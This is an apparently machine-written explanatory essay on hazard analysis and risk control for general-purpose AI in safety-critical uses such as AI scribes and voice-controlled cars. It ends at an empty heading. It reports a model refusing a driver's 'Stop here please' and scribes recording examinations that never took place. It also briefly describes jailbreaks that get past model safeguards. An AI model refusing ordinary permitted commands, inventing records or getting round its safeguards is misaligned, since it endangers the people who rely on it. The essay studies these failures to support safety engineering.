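# Hazard analysis and risk control for general-purpose AI in safety-critical applications

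## General-purpose AI in safety-critical work and the language of safety engineering

Developers train general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for a wide range of tasks, and other people then adapt or prompt them for a particular one. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are the main kind. A setting is safety-critical when a failure in it can injure or kill people, as in a hospital ward, an aircraft or a chemical plant. Safety engineering, the discipline that deals with such settings, began around 1950 with the risks of space flight and military systems (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Most of its methods depend on knowing what each part of a system is supposed to do.

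In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, a paper for the British engineering safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) argue that the breadth that makes general-purpose models useful also makes them hard to assure for narrow, safety-critical jobs. How much this matters depends on the job. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) explains that an off-the-shelf tool will do for generating pictures to replace stock photos, because little is at stake and anyone can see whether the picture is good. But someone using a tool to summarise the results of medical investigations has to foresee the likely failures and build a process around the tool to catch them.

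### Four roles a model can play

The least noticeable role is writing records. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. According to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), NHS England published a register of 19 self-certified suppliers in January 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use by the end of August and none was regulated as a medical device.

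The best count of AI scribes' errors is *One note in three* (2026), for which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. An AI model listed 13,678 suspected errors and kept the 5,898 that it rated important enough. Two AI reviewers then tried to refute each of those, with a third to break ties. After this review, 31.3% of the 565 notes still had at least one error, often in the allergy and medication details. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls, in which none could have taken place. However, the figure depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. On a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% under a strict standard to 97% under a lenient one. The study also doesn't show that scribes do worse than doctors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about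 AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says this is unclear, but reports that some patients found errors the professional had missed, including a misdiagnosis.

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) lists clinical conversational assistants among the safety-critical systems that already contain general-purpose AI. Many people use ChatGPT at home instead of a clinic's assistant. Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views in England, noticed growing use of such tools for health advice in the feedback it received during 2025. Pennell (2026), presenting those findings to a citizens' assembly in *AI- CA Views*, attributed the growth partly to long waits for family doctors, physiotherapy and the NHS telephone line.

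In a third role, the model translates a person's request into commands for a machine. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) describes a Pentagon contest in which OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones. People familiar with the plan said the technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. These limits do not protect against translation errors, because a drone that receives a mistranslated order will still carry it out.

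Finally, a model can control equipment directly, which is its least established role. Alexander treats control of medical treatment, or of a car that moves on verbal instructions, as possible but requiring long preparation first. Research on robots is further along. *ARGOS* (2026) deals with robots whose behaviour is generated on the spot from a user's requests.

The roles differ in how many steps separate a wrong output from an injury. A clinician signs the scribe's note, and someone must later act on it before anyone is harmed, whereas a controller's error reaches the equipment at once. The extra steps help only if someone checks the output along the way. A wrong allergy entry can stay in a medical record for years until a doctor prescribes from it.

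### The vocabulary, on a syringe pump

A syringe pump pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient at a programmed rate. McDermid and colleagues use a wrong dosage rate on such a pump as their example of a hazard, and the same example can help explain the other basic terms of safety engineering.

| Term | Meaning | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or death, or damage to property or the environment | The patient stops breathing after too much of an opioid |
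| Hazard | A state of the system in its setting that could lead to harm | The pump is running at the wrong rate while connected to a patient |
| Failure mode | A specific way in which a component can behave wrongly | A valve sticks, or the software recalls the wrong settings |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | The chance that a wrong rate injures a patient, together with how bad the injury would be |
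| Control | Any measure that removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its consequences | Software that rejects rates above a maximum for the drug |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the controls are in place | A wrong rate below the maximum that nobody notices |

Usage varies a little. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", which would cover the opioid itself. It uses "hazardous situation" for the circumstance in which someone is exposed to a hazard. The narrower usage in the table is more practical for design work, because the drug is always present, but engineers can count and prevent wrong infusion rates. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. A pump can therefore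 meet this definition and still hurt someone. The guide also warns against the common reading of "safe" as protected from all hazards.

The guide breaks the likelihood of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, suppose that one infusion in 1,000 starts at the wrong rate, nurses miss one in ten of those errors, and one in five of the missed errors injures the patient. The chance of injury per infusion is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 50,000. A software limit that stops 95% of wrong rates would reduce the residual risk to 1 in 1,000,000, provided that the other two figures stay the same.

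Nurses may well miss more than a tenth of the errors that get past the limit, because the limit stops gross errors, which are the ones nurses spot most easily. If they miss half, the chance of injury is 1 in 200,000, five times the hoped-for figure, though smaller errors may also do less damage, which would lower that chance. A control can therefore reduce risk much less when combined with another control than it would alone.

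ONS Voice, the news outlet of the Oncology Nursing Society, covered a 2024 recall of infusion pumps that could display incorrect doses, restart infusions wrongly or retrieve the wrong settings. *Infusion Pumps Correction*, from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, describes a fault in another model. Certain small changes at very low flow rates, such as from 0.07 to 0.06 millilitres an hour on one 10 ml syringe, triggered a false motor alarm that interrupted treatment. By July 2025 the manufacturer had received three reports of serious injury, and none of death, from this fault and a related one that blanked the screen. In the table's terms, the false alarm is the failure mode, the interrupted infusion is the hazard and the injuries are the harm. The interim control was a letter telling staff which rates to avoid and advising them to consider another pump for their sickest patients.

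A hazard can arise even when nothing has broken. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Baxter Novum IQ* (2026) gives software design as the cause. If a nurse replaces an empty syringe partway through an infusion and the new one does not support the intended rate, the pump prompts the nurse to confirm that it should continue at the highest or lowest rate the syringe allows. Engineers use the term "safety of the intended function" for whether a system is safe when it works as its designers intended. McDermid and colleagues note that this question was long an afterthought because people assumed that a working system was safe. For a language model, it is the first question to consider. When a model writes "10 mg" where the doctor said "1 mg", there is no failed part to find, and if a nurse programs a pump from that note, the patient faces the hazard in the table.

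### Upstream and downstream safety

AI developers and engineers of safety-critical systems often mean different things by "safety". *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) observes that the AI community uses the word to cover many kinds of harm, whereas in critical systems it refers to the harm a system may do to its surroundings. The meanings of "hazard" and "risk" differ in the same way. McDermid and colleagues distinguish the two bodies of work as upstream and downstream.

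Downstream safety is the work of the people who build and run a particular application. They start with the hazards the application poses where it will be used, trace each hazard back to the failures that could cause it, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. Most of these controls are architectural, such as a backup with a different design, but they also include extra rigour for the most critical parts. This work has traditionally focused on physical injury to people.

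Upstream safety is the work of the model's developer, who cannot know every way others will use the model. It focuses on what the model is capable of. Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, sets thresholds for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research. These capabilities are not hazards or failure modes in the engineer's sense, because they do not specify who would be exposed to harm, or where, when something goes wrong. Developers look for them with benchmarks and with red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and then adjust the model or put filters around it. Upstream work also moves much faster. Downstream engineers have traditionally worked towards a single decision to deploy, while a general-purpose model keeps changing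 after release and its users can adapt it too.

McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to show why a safety assessment must consider the setting. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the important controls are a limit on the force it can apply when it touches someone and very dependable control software. In a factory, the people at risk are likely to be the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and to switch it back on from a safe distance. The force limit would do little to protect a technician whose arm is inside the mechanism. A buyer could not tell from an assessment of the robot alone, however thorough, which of these controls to pay for.

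Car makers have a standard that allows a single assessment of a component to cover every use. One of the three authors advised on such an assessment for a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, the rear axle alone, or some mixture. Although there were only a handful of possible arrangements, covering them all proved more complex than analysing one actual design. Nobody can list every possible use of a language model, so a general certificate of safety for one is hard to imagine.

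Downstream organisations cannot assess risk alone either, because they need information about the model's design, and a hospital that rents access to a closed model gets very little. Coldicutt and colleagues, who reviewed 333 sources, conclude that organisations buying AI tools frequently lack the information for a meaningful risk assessment. The developer could usefully tell them how the model tends to go wrong. For instance, models can do badly on inputs unlike their training data. That is too general to act on until a downstream engineer asks whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs, and whether the misreading would put it on a dangerous path.

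The scheme has a gap where people use a model directly, which is the most popular kind of use. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about chest pain, for example, there is no downstream engineer to assess what could go wrong. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators take on such uses.

### The trouble with "guardrails"

Controls on AI models are usually called "guardrails". In *What are AI guardrails?*, written for IBM, Krantz and Jonker (2025) compare them to highway barriers, which keep a car from veering off course without slowing it down. Their definition includes policies, technical controls and monitoring. John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli discussed the idea in a December 2024 white paper, *AI Guardrails*. The University of York's announcement of the paper, *New white paper* (2024), asked whether the idea was over-simplistic and looked to safety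 engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk.

The comparison between AI guardrails and highway guardrails is limited because nobody can see where a model's safe region ends. Highway engineers can see where the road stops and the drop begins, and they put the barrier there. With a model, two questions that look almost alike to a reader may get a sound answer and a dangerous one, so designers can't tell where a barrier should go.

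Engineers can test whether a crash barrier will hold a vehicle of a certain weight at a certain speed, but nobody can measure the strength of a model's safeguards in this way. Testers can count how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the safeguards, succeed, but the count covers only the attacks they tried, and the next attacker may try something else. McDermid and colleagues cite success rates in the tens of percent, whereas failure targets in safety engineering are perhaps one in a million operations or hours. They add that the size of this shortfall depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

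Barriers also protect only those who use them properly. A highway barrier helps drivers who want to stay on the road, but it doesn't stop someone who is looking for a gap, as a user does by rewording a blocked question until an answer comes through.

A builder who specifies a filter exactly and measures what it misses loses nothing by calling it a guardrail. The harm comes when the word stands in for the specification, because it does not tell anyone which hazard the control addresses or how often it may fail. Safety engineering asks for those answers, and its practice comes down to four steps:

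1. Identify the hazards of the particular application. For the pump, these include a wrong rate and an interrupted infusion.
2. Decide how much risk reduction each hazard needs. If an injury in 50,000 infusions is too many and one in 1,000,000 is tolerable, the controls together must cut the risk twentyfold.
3. Choose controls in order of preference, with stronger kinds ahead of weaker ones. A pump that cannot exceed a safe rate is better than a label asking nurses not to.
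4. Spread the controls over several layers, so that harm follows only if all of them fail.

Identifying hazards, judging the risk and ranking the controls all follow the ISO/IEC guide. McDermid and colleagues add the principle that a design should not rely on a single control. The white paper proposes how to define layers of protection for general-purpose AI, an idea they say needs further research. Even identifying hazards is difficult, because hazard analysis usually begins with a fixed list of a machine's functions, such as "navigate" or "lift". *ARGOS* points out that a robot that acts on open-ended instructions has no such list.

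## Identifying the hazards of one application

The people who build an application around a general-purpose model have to write the missing list of functions themselves before they can look for hazards. Their description of use needs to cover the task, the users, the equipment the model can affect, the environment and the limits. For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, it might run like this:

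- Task: turn what the driver says into one command from a fixed set, such as changing speed, changing lane, stopping or leaving a car park.
- Users: one licensed driver. Passengers will also talk within range of the microphone.
- Equipment: the microphone, the transcription software, the language model, and the scripts that operate the steering, engine and brakes.
- Environment: motorways, junctions and car parks, in ordinary traffic and with road noise.
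- Limits: the driver watches the road throughout and can take over with the pedals or the wheel at any time.

Changing any line of the application's description changes the hazards. If the model runs on a distant server, a lost phone signal can leave the car without the model's output. If the driver is allowed to read a book, nobody will notice that the car has failed to stop.

The description must also say where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches one of the methods below, advise designers to include in the system whatever they can at least partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant treat the release of radioactive material as the hazard because they can control it, unlike the wind or the location of the nearest city. Similarly, the car's designers can control how close their car comes to other drivers, but they cannot control the other drivers.

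### HAZOP: guidewords applied to intended behaviour

Chemical engineers devised the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. A team takes one intended behaviour at a time, such as coolant flowing from a tank to a reactor, and applies a short list of guidewords. McDermid and colleagues give omission, commission, too much and "other than" as the guidewords for flows, and teams often add early and late. Each guideword produces a deviation, such as no coolant or the wrong liquid. The team then discusses whether the deviation could happen, what would cause it, what the consequences would be and which safeguards already exist. It records the answers in one row of a worksheet.

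The intended behaviour of the car is that it promptly carries out the manoeuvre the driver asks for. Five guidewords give these rows:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The driver says "stop" and the car receives no command | The model refuses, or the transcript is empty | The car keeps moving towards an obstacle |
| Commission | The car receives a command that nobody gave | The model invents a request, or the microphone picks up the radio | The car leaves its lane without warning |
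| Too much | The driver says "slow down a bit" and the car brakes hard | Nothing tells the model how much "a bit" is | The car is too close to the vehicle behind |
| Other than | The driver asks for the right lane and the car moves left | The transcript loses a word | The car moves into an occupied lane |
| Late | The right command arrives several seconds after the request | The model is slow | The car manoeuvres in traffic that has changed |

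Some engineers want extra guidewords for AI. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Its worked example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, perhaps because of glare, and hits a wall or a person.

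The new words are useful reminders for a team that knows little about AI, but they describe causes as much as deviations. A team that applied "other than" to "the vehicle detects what is in front of it" would identify the same problem with the reflective floor. "Overconfidence" is even harder to use on a rented model, because the team may be unable to see how confident the model was.

### The Talk2Drive experiment

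A HAZOP worksheet lists what could go wrong, but only a test can show whether it does in a given product. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for driving by voice. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the driver's words. A language model then reads the transcript and a prompt describing the driving scenario, and picks a script that would operate the car.

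The researchers gave four language models the same 30 commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. The models had no memory of earlier runs. Someone spoke every command live into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. For comparison, the researchers recorded which script a simple set of keyword rules would have selected.

| Model | Mean delay | Worst delay | Same script as the keyword rules |
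|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

All four are now older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the default in Talk2Drive, dates from 2023, and the other three date from late 2025. Each delay is the time from speech to command, except where the table notes otherwise. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it would travel 51 metres during the fastest model's average delay and nearly 3 kilometres during Gemini's longest delay.

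Feakins and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but abandoned it because it was too slow. They conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is too broad for their evidence, which comes from preview versions of one company's models in one configuration. But they are right to give the worst delay as much weight as the average, since quick answers to other requests don't help a driver who needs to stop.

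The most striking error came at the intersection, where the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose the stop script.

Whisper also introduced transcription errors, getting an average of 9% to 17% of the words wrong, depending on the run. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, it returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose to change to the left lane. In the run with Gemini, it transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as the single word "you", and the model chose to stop, which happened to be right. The speaker repeated the commands for each model, so the models did not all receive the same text, and the differences in their results partly reflect Whisper's transcription errors.

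The agreement figures also need careful interpretation. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules and all four models chose to change to the left lane, presumably to overtake. A model that simply sped up would have counted as disagreeing. The researchers therefore treat the rules as a fixed baseline, not as the correct answers.

Thirty commands are too few to show how often any of this would happen on the road, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Even a model that refused one command in ten would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a refusal. The test also had no traffic and no driver who might brake. But a hazard analysis first has to establish what can happen, and one occurrence is enough to establish that. The four runs together produced at least one failure from each of the worksheet's omission, commission, "other than" and late rows.

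### Fault trees and FMEA: tracing causes and effects

Once a team knows a hazard, it can use fault tree analysis to work down to the causes. The hazard goes at the top. Below it the analysts write the events that could bring it about, and join them with an OR gate if any one is enough or an AND gate if all must happen together. They repeat this for each event until they reach basic faults. For the failure to stop, the upper part of the tree would be:

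The car fails to stop in time if and only if the driver does not brake in time and at least one of the following also occurs: no usable transcript, a refusal, a wrong command, a late command, or a script failure.

If the causes are rare and independent, the analysts add probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate. Suppose that the five technical causes together affect one stop command in 100, and that the driver fails to brake in one of 20 such cases. The car then fails to stop in time once in 2,000 commands. The tree also shows that any one of the five causes is enough to defeat the voice system, which leaves the driver as the only safeguard.

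A fault tree's probability calculations are less reliable than its diagram. Leveson and Thomas object that the calculations treat failures as random events with stable probabilities, which does not hold for software or people. In their example, a manufacturer had calculated that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. An analyst who had multiplied the chance of smoke by the chance of a ventilation fault would have missed this link. Chambers' fault tree for the factory vehicle has a similar link, since "insufficient or biased training data" appears in it twice.

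Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the components and the ways each can fail, then trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. In a common variant, they also score each failure mode by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to set priorities.

Chambers gives a score of 315 (9 × 5 × 7) to a vision system that misreads its surroundings and may miss a person. An attack on the sensors that could hide a real obstacle scores 160 (10 × 2 × 8), which is less than the 168 for a planning fault whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movement and longer journeys. The scores are only illustrative, but they show that multiplication can rank a failure with the highest severity score below a milder one that happens more often. A team that uses such scores should also look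 at severity separately.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is hard to apply to a language model because the model can produce endless different wrong sentences, whereas a component such as a resistor can fail in only a few known ways. Engineers can instead classify the model's failures by what reaches the next component. Whatever the model's wording, the car's controls can receive no command, a wrong one, a late one or one that nobody asked for.

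### STPA: when nothing has failed

Fault trees and FMEA work best when something has failed, but Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which no part failed. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger. The system therefore kept the thrust reversers locked, a protection against pilots deploying them in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. In a less serious case in Washington state, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed on ferries, which moved the cars while their engines were off, so the cars were stranded on deck and the ferry service came to a standstill.

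A voice-controlled car can have the same kind of accident. Suppose a driver says "move left" while a motorcycle is alongside. Whisper transcribes the words correctly, the model picks the right script, and the car moves left at once. Every component works correctly, but the car hits the motorcycle because the intended function, obeying the driver, is unsafe in that situation. Car makers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, whose rules are discussed later with the safety case.

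System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Analysts model the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked. Leveson and Thomas set out the steps, which are as follows for the car.

1. State the losses that the analysis should prevent. Here they are death or injury to anyone in or near the car, and damage to vehicles and other property.
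2. List the hazards, described as states of the whole system. One is that the car comes too close to another road user or object (H-1), and another is that it stops where following traffic cannot avoid it (H-2). The handbook recommends no more than seven to ten, with no mention of particular components and no use of the word "unsafe", which would leave open what the dangerous state is. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint: the car must keep a minimum distance from other road users.
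3. Draw the control structure. The driver instructs the language model, the model commands the vehicle controls, and these move the car. Arrows in the other direction show feedback, such as what the driver sees. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, and the diagram shows where that picture comes from.
4. Identify the unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous because the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
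5. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the dangerous command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to the hazards. An example from the motorcycle case is: "The language model provides the change-lane-left command while another road user occupies the left lane (H-1)." The context has to be the true state of the road, not the model's estimate of it. A wrong estimate is one possible cause of the unsafe control action and belongs with the loss scenarios.

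Several scenarios could lead to this command. The model may receive no information about the left lane. The transcription may have changed "right" to "left". The lane may have been clear when the driver spoke but filled up during a three-second delay. Or the driver may have assumed the car would check the lane, while the designers assumed the driver had already looked. Only the transcription error would appear in an ordinary list of component failures. The analysis leads to a requirement that the vehicle controls, which can read the car's sensors, block a lane change unless the lane is clear.

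Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates and their handbook does not give the data, so the claim needs independent support. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) also favour STPA, but in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* they call it tedious and describe its cost as the main obstacle to wider use.

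The method carries over to AI. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast screening. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image tools. They found the steps worked but needed adapting where the models were opaque, acted autonomously or produced complex outputs.

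Their success came partly from choosing cases in which they could work closely with developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. A firm that rents access to a closed model can still draw the control structure of its own product, but it will have to treat the model as a black box.

### From general causes to failure modes

People discussing the dangers of language models usually mention hallucination, in which a model states something false or invented with apparent confidence, or distributional shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike its training data. Neither can be entered directly in a hazard worksheet. McDermid and colleagues compare such problems to what engineers call the physics of failure, meaning general mechanisms like corrosion. Corrosion explains why metal parts weaken, but an engineer also has to know which part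 is corroding and what that part supports.

They suggest calling these general problems "GPAI deviation classes", by analogy with HAZOP. An analyst would take a class and work out how it could show itself in one application. For the car trained on French roads, the analyst would ask whether it misreads German signs, whether signs that look the same also mean the same, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. A smaller sign could make the car react too late, which is a failure mode an engineer can test for.

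The same step works for the voice-controlled car:

- Hallucination becomes "the model issues a lane change when the transcript is empty". On a highway this could cause a collision, while in a chat window an invented request would merely puzzle the user.
- Excessive refusal becomes "the model does not issue the stop command". Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and for a chatbot in doubt, declining is usually the cautious choice. In a moving car it removes the safest action available.
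- Loss of context becomes "the model forgets that the driver has just asked it to stay behind a lorry". Feakins and colleagues note that models are not designed for continuous situations, and that nobody knows whether a model's view of the world will stay consistent from one moment to the next.

McDermid and colleagues call the idea of deviation classes speculative. "Deviation" is a clear term for a conventional system because the system has a narrow purpose to deviate from, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose. They also suggest sorting the faults that developers find in red teaming and field tests into classes that downstream engineers could use. This approach may be more practical because it starts from observed behaviour, but it would require developers to publish their findings in a form that a car maker or hospital could apply.

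### Whether anyone can list the hazards in advance

All these methods assume that a team can identify the hazards before the system goes into use. That assumption is open to doubt for a language model, which accepts any sentence and can produce almost any other. Feakins and colleagues warn in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI can be too complex for assurance methods built for specific contexts. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that in safety analysis generally, nobody can verify before deployment that a list of failures is complete, and some failures are discovered only through incidents years later.

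A system has far fewer hazards than its model has possible errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop, a transcript that turns "stop" into "shop", and a delay of 105 seconds are different errors, but they all lead to the same hazard, a car that keeps moving when it should stop. A car can injure people by coming too close to something, leaving the road, or stopping in a dangerous place, and in few other ways. Designers can list these hazards without predicting the model's exact words, and can then look for controls that work whatever the model outputs.

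This reply depends on what the model is connected to. In Talk2Drive the model chooses among prepared scripts. If the designers let it write its own programs for the car's computer, it could also switch off a warning or change a setting, and the list of hazards would have to grow. The hazards of a household robot are even harder to list. It might press too hard on someone's arm, leave a pan on a lit stove, mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, or hand a person the wrong tablets. These have little in common physically, and a single hazard that covered them all, such as "the robot injures someone", would be too vague to suggest any control. The number of hazards grows with the equipment and materials the model can act on, and hardly at all with the number of sentences it can produce.

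Even a complete list of hazards would not identify their causes. Leveson and Thomas say that their types of unsafe control action are provably complete, so every dangerous command must fall under one of them. But an analyst still has to think of the context that makes a command dangerous, such as the motorcycle alongside, and cannot derive it from a proof. The reply therefore justifies listing hazards in advance for a narrow application like the car, but not treating the list as final, and the team should reopen it after an incident, a change of model or a new use.

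### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis takes experts a long time, and several groups have tested whether language models can do some of the work. The models are fast and cheap enough for this. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) produced about 200 draft worksheet rows in 20 minutes for experts to review. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), the cheapest model wrote a worksheet for about one US cent.

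Lee and colleagues gave a plant diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, and compared the results with an expert's worksheet. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A worksheet can use the right terms in the right columns and still describe events that make no sense for the plant. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and suggested too narrow a range of ways to reduce risk.

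Tests of other methods gave mixed results. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of model responses, and that Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA on their own. Neither followed up on its earlier answers, which is a serious fault because each step of STPA builds on the one before.

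*Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which covers an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, is more hopeful. It concludes that ChatGPT may be inadequate on its own but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compares models' analyses with those of experienced engineers and also sees the models as aids, not replacements.

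Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best available, so they probably overstate the error rates of current models. Tetteh and colleagues used newer models and had software enforce part of the analysis. For every command of every controller, their tool creates a space for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or justify leaving it empty. This prevents the model from accidentally skipping a case. But the model also draws the control structure, and if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no spaces for that controller's commands.

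With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Differences between the systems may explain some of that range, and a longer list is not necessarily better, but a team that relied on one run would not know what another model might have added. Tetteh and colleagues also name familiar faults of AI safety tools, including citations of standards that do not exist and constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

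A missing hazard is harder to notice than a false citation, which an expert can catch by checking it. Siddique argues that an AI draft makes missing hazards even harder to notice. Engineers who begin with the draft tend to adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they think of that isn't in it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

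Reading a model's draft before looking for hazards could cancel the benefit of using the model. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and together find 85%. If reading the model's draft first cuts the engineer's own share to 40%, they both miss 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and together find 70%, the same as the engineer working alone.

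The size of the effect in real safety teams is unknown. Siddique's theory rests partly on estimates, such as that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft. The closest field evidence the paper cites comes from 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Still, a team can guard against the effect simply by having engineers write their own analysis before they ask the model what they have missed.

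## How much risk reduction is needed and what tests can show

A list of hazards does not tell a team how rare each one has to become. For that, the team needs a tolerable risk, the level people will accept in return for the benefits of an activity. Many teams start from a risk matrix, a table that sets severity against likelihood. For the voice-controlled car, a matrix with invented figures might look like this:

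| Worst likely outcome | More than 1 in 1,000 journeys | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruises | Reduce | Accept | Accept |
| Serious injury | Unacceptable | Reduce | Accept |
| Death | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Reduce |

A matrix is quick to use, but the result depends on how finely the team divides the hazards. Suppose the car's failure to stop causes a serious injury once in 200,000 journeys, which falls under "Reduce". If the team splits that hazard by cause into ten equally frequent ones, each causes a serious injury once in 2,000,000 journeys and falls under "Accept", although the car has not changed. The team therefore also needs a risk limit for the whole system.

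Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggests such limits for the risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable: a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for society's wider benefit.
- Broadly acceptable: a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000,000 for either.
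- Tolerable: anything in between, provided that someone assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

A low risk to each person can still add up to many deaths. If 50 million patients each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from an error in an AI-written record, about 50 would die every year. HSE acknowledges that society may reject such a total. It also proposes that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. Deaths scattered across thousands of clinics would not count as one accident under that criterion, even if a single faulty model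 update caused them all.

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when they already meet a set limit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 court judgment, under which an employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A measure can therefore be required even if it costs more than its benefit is worth, especially where the risk is large. By this reasoning, a hospital whose AI scribe already meets its target should still add a cheap check of allergies against the patient's old record.

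Inspectors usually avoid this weighing by comparing an employer's precautions with established good practice. Little such practice exists for general-purpose AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. For a new technology, HSE advises employers to follow whatever good practice exists and then compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles, which requires an estimate of the risk.

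### From the whole system to one hazard

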